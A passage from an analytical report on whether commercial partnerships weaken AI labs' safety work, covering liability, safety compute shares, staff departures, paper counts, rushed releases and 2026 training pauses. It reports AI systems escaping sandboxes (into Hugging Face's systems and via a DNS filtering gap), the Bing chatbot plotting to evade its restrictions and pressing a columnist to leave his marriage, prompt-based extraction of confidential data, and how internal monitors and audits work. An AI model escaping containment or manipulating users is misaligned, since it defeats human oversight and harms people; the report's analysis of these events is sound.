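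The law can change this by making the companies pay for the harm. The next table again assumes that the provider gets half of what the companies save.

| Share of outsiders' harm the companies must pay for | Companies' total saving | Provider receives | Does the provider do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 | No |
| Half | 18 | 9 | No |
| All | 33 | 16.5 | Yes |

If the law charges the companies for half the harm, the safety work is worth almost twice as much to them as it costs, but the provider still doesn't do it. The law would have to charge the companies for about 57% of the harm before the provider did the work. Partnerships don't remove this problem, because the partners don't bear the outsiders' losses either. More partners would help only if each saved something, and an office software firm may save nothing from research into whether a model is hiding its aims.

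Safer products can also do more harm in total. In an extension of the model that counts harm to consumers, Tsoy notes that safety investment increases sales, and that some accidents happen however well the AI is trained. If those accidents cause most of the harm, the extra sales could add more harm than the extra training prevents.

#### Making someone pay

Contracts can settle which company pays for an accident. Warranties, indemnities and exclusions typically determine how far a company can pass losses up the supply chain, according to a UK legal task force cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons. People outside the chain have no such contract. Lawfare reports that in the 19th century, people without a contract usually couldn't sue the maker of a faulty product. *MacPherson v. Buick* opened the way for them to sue in the early 20th century. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive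 now extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to makers of defective components and software, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. But liability gives a company a reason to be careful only if someone can trace the harm to it, a point *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes about AI agents.

Tsoy's result that it hardly matters which company is liable depends on the firms knowing how safe the model is when they agree on a price. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a case where the user lacks this knowledge, because a doctor or architect uses an AI system whose accuracy depends on spending that only its developer can see. Making the user liable encourages careful checking but gives the developer no reason to spend more on accuracy. Making the developer liable does the reverse. De Chiara and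 colleagues find that user liability is better only when the user's checking is critical, and that developer liability becomes better once the technology is accurate enough. They also suggest that Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output could commit Microsoft to preventing infringements. Their assumption seems more realistic than Tsoy's for dangers that a partner can't detect before signing.

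Liability also fails against a company that can't pay, which lawyers call judgment-proof. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that downstream firms are often smaller than the developers. A law that held only the downstream firms responsible would therefore run into this problem sooner. The insurance that Trout favours would help because risk-based premiums make a company pay for expected losses in advance. The law would have to require this insurance, since a company has no reason to insure itself against losses it would never pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) considers the government as insurer of last resort, but concedes that even governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe.

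Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits may also discourage labs from investigating or disclosing poorly understood risks, although society relies heavily on labs to find them. Ramakrishnan defends negligence lawsuits as part of the answer, but wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that labs are investigating and reducing these risks.

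## Whether safety work keeps its share of staff, computing power and research

The most direct sign that partnerships take resources from safety work would be a safety team losing people or computing power while sales through partners grow. Labs rarely publish figures that would show this. The public evidence comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023, people who have left OpenAI and Anthropic, one week of Anthropic's computing figures, and counts of published papers.

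### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) describes this as a pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to the team. The actual promise was smaller and harder to check. It covered 20% of the computing stock OpenAI had in July 2023. If that stock doubled every six months, as in Gan's baseline scenario, the promised amount would have been only about 6% of the total by May 2024. OpenAI also made the promise to a research problem rather than to the team, so it could count other teams' work towards it.

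In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after founding it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute" in recent months, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its share of computing power had never come close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

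These reports don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The company had more than three years left and could have supplied most of the computing power later, although it had just closed the team most likely to ask for it. Leike's complaint is stronger evidence, because it is first-hand and doesn't depend on how one reads the 20% promise. He said the people OpenAI had hired for what it called one of its hardest problems couldn't get enough computing power to do the work. But most research leaders think their own team deserves more, so he may overstate the shortage.

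Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had also left in the preceding months. Kokotajlo had lost trust in the company's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. The people who left had other places to work. Within weeks Leike had joined Anthropic and Sutskever had founded Safe Superintelligence, so two of OpenAI's most prominent safety researchers stayed in the field. Salib therefore goes too far in arguing that people so worried about AI would leave the leading lab only if it had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety.

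### Microsoft, ChatGPT or the boardroom

Microsoft supplied OpenAI's chips as its exclusive cloud provider at the time, so without the partnership OpenAI would have had much less computing power to promise to any team. This complicates the case against Microsoft, although as OpenAI's largest partner it is an obvious candidate for blame. Leike blamed products and didn't name Microsoft. Salib points to OpenAI's soaring user numbers, its rising valuation and the threat of regulation as possible motives.

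The growth of ChatGPT fits the evidence better. Every ChatGPT conversation uses chips that could run an experiment, so OpenAI would have faced a shortage even if it had sold only to its own users. Demand from Microsoft's customers may have made it worse, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

A boardroom dispute could explain why the safety team in particular was short of computing power. Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and most of them lost their seats when Altman returned soon afterwards. A team whose co-leader has just tried to remove the chief executive is in a weak position to argue with him for more computing power. The timing also fits, since the shortage Leike described came in the months after Altman's return.

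The most likely explanation combines the last two. ChatGPT made chips scarce, and the dispute weakened the safety team's claim to them. Internal records could overturn this explanation. If they showed that managers refused an experiment to free chips for a Microsoft launch, the case that a commercial partner diluted the lab's safety focus would be much stronger.

OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its other research groups. That may have brought them closer to the people training new models, but it made safety work harder to count. Zico Kolter's board committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group now oversee safety at OpenAI, and they decide or advise on releases. Neither is known to control a fixed allotment of staff or chips, and there seems to be no current public figure for the share of staff or chips that OpenAI gives to safety.

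### Anthropic at more than 5,000 people

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Former employees told Nolan that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early recruits came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

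Five people are a small sample, but the complaint is easy to believe. A company's culture can weaken while its safety department grows, and someone who joins to sell software to banks has probably thought less about AI catastrophes than someone who quit OpenAI over concern about them. Nolan links the difficulty to growth and the pressures of being a public company. Partnerships contributed to that growth, but direct sales, which grew about as fast in 2026, would have required much hiring on their own.

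Anthropic's official documents contain few figures on safety's share of its resources. Its *Public Benefit Report* lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five goals. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei promises "concrete proof of our progress", and the figures Anthropic puts first are about what people have done with Claude, such as finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. These results may matter more to the public than spending does, but they don't show how much of the company's effort goes to safety.

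Accounting rules require US companies to report what they spend on research, but not how much of that is for safety. Anthropic also groups safety research with biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, so a total for that group would reveal little about safety spending.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it, because Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A company has some reason to understate how much profit it will give up for safety when selling shares, and to overstate it when recruiting researchers or talking to lawmakers. So a lab could give quite different impressions of its safety spending without changing its budget.

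#### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself. According to the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

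Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, but did not call it fake. In Coxon's view, researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

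Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here." Giving his personal view, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In November an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of AI systems "that put safety and humans at the center".

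Hubinger's post is good evidence that Anthropic's safety research is insufficient, since he runs a large part of it and has no obvious reason to belittle it. It is weaker evidence that partnerships have diluted the lab's focus on safety, because research on a problem this hard could be insufficient even at a lab that gave it all its computing power. Coxon also described pressure from competing labs, which Anthropic would face even if Amazon did not sell access to Claude.

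### One week of Anthropic's computing

The best available figure on resources comes from Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes the share of the company's research that AI now performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research and development took about 12%, though some of that may have been safety research.

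Data from one week can't show whether the share is rising or falling. Yearly safety figures covering the growth in cloud resale since 2023 would be far more useful for judging the effect of partnerships. A longer series may follow, because Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators, working inside the company, monitor measures like these.

Anthropic also warned that the 6% doesn't measure its total effort on safety. It explained that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is reasonable, since a researcher may spend weeks thinking about an experiment that runs in an hour.

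The caveat is in some tension with Anthropic's argument that some safety research needs the largest models, although they can both be true, since a model can be very expensive to build but fairly cheap to study. In that case, most of the money raised in the name of safety research pays for building the model, which makes AI more powerful whether or not the research succeeds.

#### Can outsiders check the figure?

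Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The total is easier to verify than the share used for safety, because an inspector can count chips and measure how heavily they are used, but has to understand an experiment to know its purpose.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. If a lab now counts a training method with both effects as safety work, it would have to report a lower safety share even though its work hadn't changed. The paper's sample disclosure is for an invented lab that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for research with little effect on capabilities, and another 4%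 to run classifiers that detect misuse by customers.

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish figures regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the labs class as outside capability research. An outside auditor would check the results. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to around 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error could exceed the total Anthropic reports using for safety. Such audits might catch a lab secretly expanding its capability research by half, but they could easily miss a small safety team losing half its chips.

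#### When computing does the work of staff

Computing power may become a better measure of safety effort than headcount, because AI is taking over work that people used to do. By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work entirely without people.

Much of the supervision is automatic too. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitors examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents inside the company and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of the most serious reach a human reviewer.

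A safety department could therefore stay the same size and oversee far more work. It could also fall behind unnoticed if the monitors miss the cases that most need human attention. Adding reviewers would help only if they had time to look beyond the 50 transcripts the system ranks highest.

### What a larger share could buy

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a few percentage points of computing power could matter. It starts with a lab that puts 50% of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Over 18 months, the lab goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, so the same discovery does more good in the second month than in the sixteenth.

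The model adds up the danger over the 18 months to get a total, *H*. The chance of a catastrophe is then:

*P = 1 − e^(−H)*

Gan calculates what happens if customers give up 11.5% of their service over the 18 months (about two months' worth) and the lab uses the freed computing power for safety. The table shows the results for two starting levels of risk, with the values of *H* they imply.

| Chance of catastrophe at the original shares | *H* | Chance with more safety computing | *H* |
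|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 51% | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 14% | 0.15 |

In both cases the extra safety computing roughly halves the total danger. Gan assumes that the value of service to customers rises with the square root of the computing used to provide it. If the lab made the same cut every month, the customers' share of computing would fall from 45% to about 35% and the safety share would rise from 5% to about 15%. Gan finds it better to do more of the safety work early.

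These are large benefits for a modest sacrifice, but they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research progresses, and Gan presents the numbers as a scenario built on judgements about risk. The model also includes only one lab. Real customers who received worse service for 18 months might move to a competitor, taking the money for safety research with them.

#### Customers or capability research?

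The lab could instead take the extra computing power from capability research. Models would then improve more slowly, giving safety researchers more time to prepare for each new level of ability. But people would also spend longer living with each dangerous level before safety research caught up with the next one, and customers would wait longer for better models.

With the original shares, it is better in the model to take chips from customers than from capability research, as long as customers can use the computing power freed when capability research ends. The reverse is true when capability research takes more than about 64% of the total. Gan reports that one frontier lab's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. For a lab like that, it is better in the model to take the chips from capability research, even if customers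 could use every chip released later.

The 73% is also relevant to the claim that partners crowd out safety work. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use, and says that demand for computing has historically exceeded supply. So safety researchers do compete with customers for chips, as critics of partnerships claim. But paying customers aren't the main competitor if they account for at most 27% of the spending, and partners' customers account for only part of that.

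If safety gets 6% of research and development computing, as in Anthropic's July figure, doubling that share would take about one sixteenth of the other 94%, without making customers wait longer for answers.

Customers still influence what the lab does with the rest. They want stronger models, and so do the partners who sell them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Partnerships probably put more pressure on safety work by increasing the rewards for a stronger model than by using up chips. The pressure would be much the same if Anthropic sold everything itself.

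### What the labs publish

Published research offers a longer record than any of the computing figures. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues, covers January 2020 to March 2025. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. They took most of the papers from a public research database and added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

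Strauss and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini model to identify papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts, and to help sort them into eight categories. Of the 1,178 papers identified, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies. The researchers then divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

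By this count, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. As the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, research on ethics and bias declined until universities did almost all of it. Two AI models estimated that even among the papers on testing, only about 15% to 35% dealt in any depth with models in real use.

Alignment is the part of the field most concerned with losing control of AI, so its growth doesn't suggest that customers pulled researchers away from catastrophic risk. Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift to commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first, and they regard both as a problem. The two are hard to separate because the methods that stop a model from ignoring its developers' intentions also make it better at following a customer's instructions, and so easier to sell.

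A separate keyword search gives more detail on topics that business customers care about. The first two columns of figures in the table show the search results, adjusted for authorship. The last two show those results divided by the total number of papers, which is 3,578 for the universities and 1,527 for the companies.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
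|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but less than half as often about medicine. This fits the theory that customers pay for safety work on faults they can see, since a business notices quickly when a model invents a fact or breaks its code. With only 24 papers, it is no more than a hint. Hospitals and banks are valuable customers too, but their needs led to little published research.

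Evidence is thinnest on how businesses use AI models, which is where partnerships matter most. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Strauss and colleagues criticise it for covering only users of Anthropic's own app and leaving out businesses that use the model through the API.

#### Why papers are a poor measure of effort

A lab does a lot of safety work that never becomes a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although every large AI company runs such systems. Counting papers also gives a short note the same weight as two years' work.

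The citation figures also omit OpenAI's best-known alignment paper, which described how to train a model to follow instructions using people's ratings. That paper has about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's other papers in the collection combined. The data end in March 2025, before most of the growth in Anthropic's cloud sales, so they can't show how the company responded to that growth.

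Secrecy may be the most serious difficulty. The industry published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and the drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which had published far more than any other lab. Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that Google DeepMind might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. They also think the lab's shift from pure research to building Gemini probably contributed.

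Google sells mainly through products it owns, so an outside partner is an unlikely cause of that drop. The research it withholds may still make Gemini safer, but other labs can't use safety methods they haven't seen. Nobody outside Google can tell whether its researchers are doing less safety work or only publishing less of it.

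## Whether partners' schedules or safety tests decide when a model is released

A partner's influence should be easier to see in release decisions than in research budgets, because release dates are known and employees who wanted more time sometimes tell reporters why they didn't get it. The two best-documented cases date from 2022 and early 2023, when Microsoft had a licence to run OpenAI's models itself and was rushing to add them to its search engine, Bing.

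### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021, before any law required such a review. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review before its first release or its use in another product. The review included investigating what the model could do. Microsoft says the companies followed this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

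In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Concerns about the test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times he had heard that it used GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release until March 2023, and that Microsoft had gone ahead without the joint board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that the test hadn't used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that the test had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site that summarised an investigation by the New Yorker.

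By the same account, OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman hadn't mentioned it. The account also describes OpenAI's leaders as unaware of the test at the time, but someone at the company must have known about it to advise against it. Perhaps the staff who worked with Microsoft knew and the directors didn't.

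Microsoft has confirmed which model it used. The claim that it skipped the review comes from former insiders and second-hand reports, though it is specific and more than one person has made it. If the claim is true, a partner decided when the public would first use a frontier model, and the body set up to prevent that failed to do so. Authority over releases is one of the four measures of safety focus, and OpenAI would have lost it in this case even if its staff were testing the model as carefully as before.

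### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the first public users on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. The chatbot ran on an unfinished version of that model. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to integrate the technology more slowly and train it further first.

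The chatbot soon behaved erratically. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* reports that the chatbot argued with users, plotted ways to escape its restrictions and tried to persuade a newspaper columnist to leave his marriage. It also gave false answers, and users got it to reveal confidential information by wording their instructions cleverly.

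Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns in a conversation and 50 a day, because the model tended to go wrong in long conversations. It later relaxed the limits, according to Neowin. The extra training that OpenAI had recommended might have improved the model itself, rather than only cutting conversations short before they went wrong.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and people at OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying they had warned Microsoft. But the release dates support their account. Microsoft and OpenAI had nearly the same model and the same competitor, Google, which had announced its own chatbot the day before the Bing launch. OpenAI still waited until March, five weeks after Microsoft, and that difference is hard to explain by the race with Google alone. This is one of the few cases where we can compare when a lab and its partner released nearly the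 same model.

Bing embarrassed Microsoft and upset some users, but the harm was modest, and a defender of learning from use could call it a reasonable way to learn. The same arrangement would be much more worrying with a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the partner could again release it before the lab thought it was ready.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

The next complaints were about OpenAI's own launches. In 2023 the company promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. The following spring, it was preparing to launch GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May. Some members of the safety team felt pressed to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic harm in time for the launch, according to three people familiar with the events cited in a 2024 Sun Journal report. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before the tests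 began. The company said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

According to those sources, OpenAI's leaders set the release date, which was one day before Google's annual developer conference. Microsoft offered the model on Azure the same day, so it also benefited from the schedule, but that isn't evidence that Microsoft asked for that date.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's same-day summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI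 cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated safety framework. A former employee told Obsolete that it was hard to tell, even from inside the company, what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was responsible.

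A cut in testing time from six months to a few days is large enough to worry about, even though time is only a rough guide to the quality of testing. Some reduction is reasonable, because a computer can put a hundred thousand questions to a model overnight, and an update to an existing model may need less study than GPT-4, which was a large step up from its predecessor. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Testers with a week can't find problems of that kind unless the automated tests already look for them.

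### Partners or rivals?

City AM attributes OpenAI's haste in 2025 to its race with Google, Meta and xAI, an explanation that also fits the GPT-4o launch. In both cases the people who complained were working to dates that suited OpenAI's own products, and a lab with no partners would have had the same reasons to hurry.

The Bing case is different because the partner wanted to release sooner than the lab did, partly because Microsoft was rushing to take search users from Google. A partnership can therefore bring a second company's competitive worries into a lab's release schedule. OpenAI already competed with Google in AI, and through Microsoft it was also drawn into competition over search advertising.

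Partners can also slow a release. In July 2025, Microsoft was preparing to offer xAI's Grok 4 on Azure when an earlier version of the Grok chatbot praised Hitler on X. TechStory reports that Microsoft, which usually puts OpenAI's models on Azure soon after their launch, held Grok 4 back for weeks of red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Early results reportedly showed serious problems. Microsoft had its own reputation to protect, and xAI had been less careful. But the delay applied only to Microsoft's marketplace, and people could already use Grok 4 through xAI.

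By 2025, Microsoft had pushed ahead of one lab and later held back another lab's model. It seems to have acted differently because it wanted the first product more. It saw Bing's chatbot as a rare chance to catch up with Google, while Grok was one more model in a marketplace that already had OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 the labs began to pause their own work. The first pause at OpenAI followed an accident in July, when a model broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company had tools that could have caught the model but hadn't used them in that test because it had underestimated the model.

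OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results) on its newest models meant for release. Some of that work had resumed, but its largest planned run remained on hold.

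Executives gave no estimate of how much time they would lose. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the new monitoring continually uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When OpenAI took this on, its second-quarter revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed.

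The pause hardly affected customers. Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was on sale and so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power. It stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect service for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

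The second pause began on 20 September, after an AI agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. In July, this had taken a week. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and decided not to restart the run in which the escape happened. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) notes that the pause covered only internal work. ChatGPT and the public API ran as usual, so firms that had built products on OpenAI's models could keep selling them.

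Then, on 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would act without permission. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

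The timing of the delay makes it the best evidence from the year that a safety test can outweigh a commercial date. Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual conference the next day for developers who build products on its models. It isn't public whether OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra there, but few companies would choose that week to announce that their new model wasn't ready. However, AI executives were meeting President Trump on the day of the conference, under pressure to show that they could control their systems, and a delay was probably easier to explain at the White House than another escape would have been.

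OpenAI kept some of the restrictions after the pause ended. Under rules it published in November, it trains its models without a live internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest known delay of the year was for its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had the models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Before that, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic gave access only to a few partners that do defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei thinks the wait "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The partners helped Anthropic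 limit the release, because it could put the models to use without selling them to everyone.

On 30 November Amodei announced two further delays. First, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No accident had prompted the decision. Second, Anthropic will not generally release new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Amodei gave no end date for this second delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the two as a single six-week delay to a release, but the six weeks apply to the start of pretraining, long before a model is ready to sell.

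The two delays affect partners differently. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the pretraining delay doesn't change the availability of Anthropic's current models. The release hold applies to models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could otherwise have started selling, and Amodei said it had pushed back some launches. He didn't say which launches or how much revenue they would have brought in. It is also not known whether any partner objected.

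Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the earlier moves are indefinite. A hundred people are only about 2% of a company of more than 5,000, but a larger share of the few teams that can train a frontier model. In the long run, moving them may set Anthropic back more than the six weeks.

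Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement. They rose by about 7% when the market opened after it. The delay may still have hurt the share price, which was also responding to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. Still, chief executives now have less reason to fear that shareholders will punish caution.

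#### Two or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The group suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

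The estimate is so small because Anthropic is continuing its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods on smaller models, so the run that starts in January should be better than one started in November would have been. This improvement makes up for most of the lost time.

Lifland expects more from another measure than from the pretraining delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. In the group's model, keeping to this as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait would apply to each new model, while the pretraining delay happens once. It limits how Anthropic uses a model for its own research, so it needn't stop partners from selling anything.

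These forecasts come from a model of AI progress with very wide uncertainty, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei proposes. But the number is small because research continues during the delay, and that reason doesn't depend on the details of the forecast.

### What a delay proves while the old models stay on sale

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. In August, people had similarly suggested that OpenAI could use "paused for safety" as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily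 tell whether a pause is really for safety. The transfer of more than 100 staff is harder to explain as ordinary scheduling, since Anthropic wouldn't need to move them to cover a gap in its schedule.

Even a sincere delay to training costs a lab little at first. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly $185 million a day. The table uses that rate to compare three kinds of six-week disruption. It assumes that cloud marketplaces still bring in 48% of sales. The 10% boost from a new model is an invented figure.

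| What happens for six weeks | Sales lost | Part lost through cloud marketplaces | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops selling every model | $7.8 billion | $3.7 billion | At once |
| A finished model that would raise sales by 10% stays off the market | $780 million | $370 million | At once |
| Pretraining of such a model starts late | Up to $780 million | Up to $370 million | Months later, if the lab doesn't catch up |

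The pretraining delay is the smallest sacrifice of the three. It doesn't affect partners until the model would have been ready, and by then the lab may have made up the time. The delay is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety, but almost no evidence of what the company would do if a safety test clashed with a partner's launch.

The release hold is better evidence on that question because it keeps finished work out of the marketplaces. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is similar evidence. Both are smaller steps than withdrawing a model that partners already sell, which would break products their customers rely on. Anthropic did withdraw models from sale in June 2026, but the US government had ordered it to.

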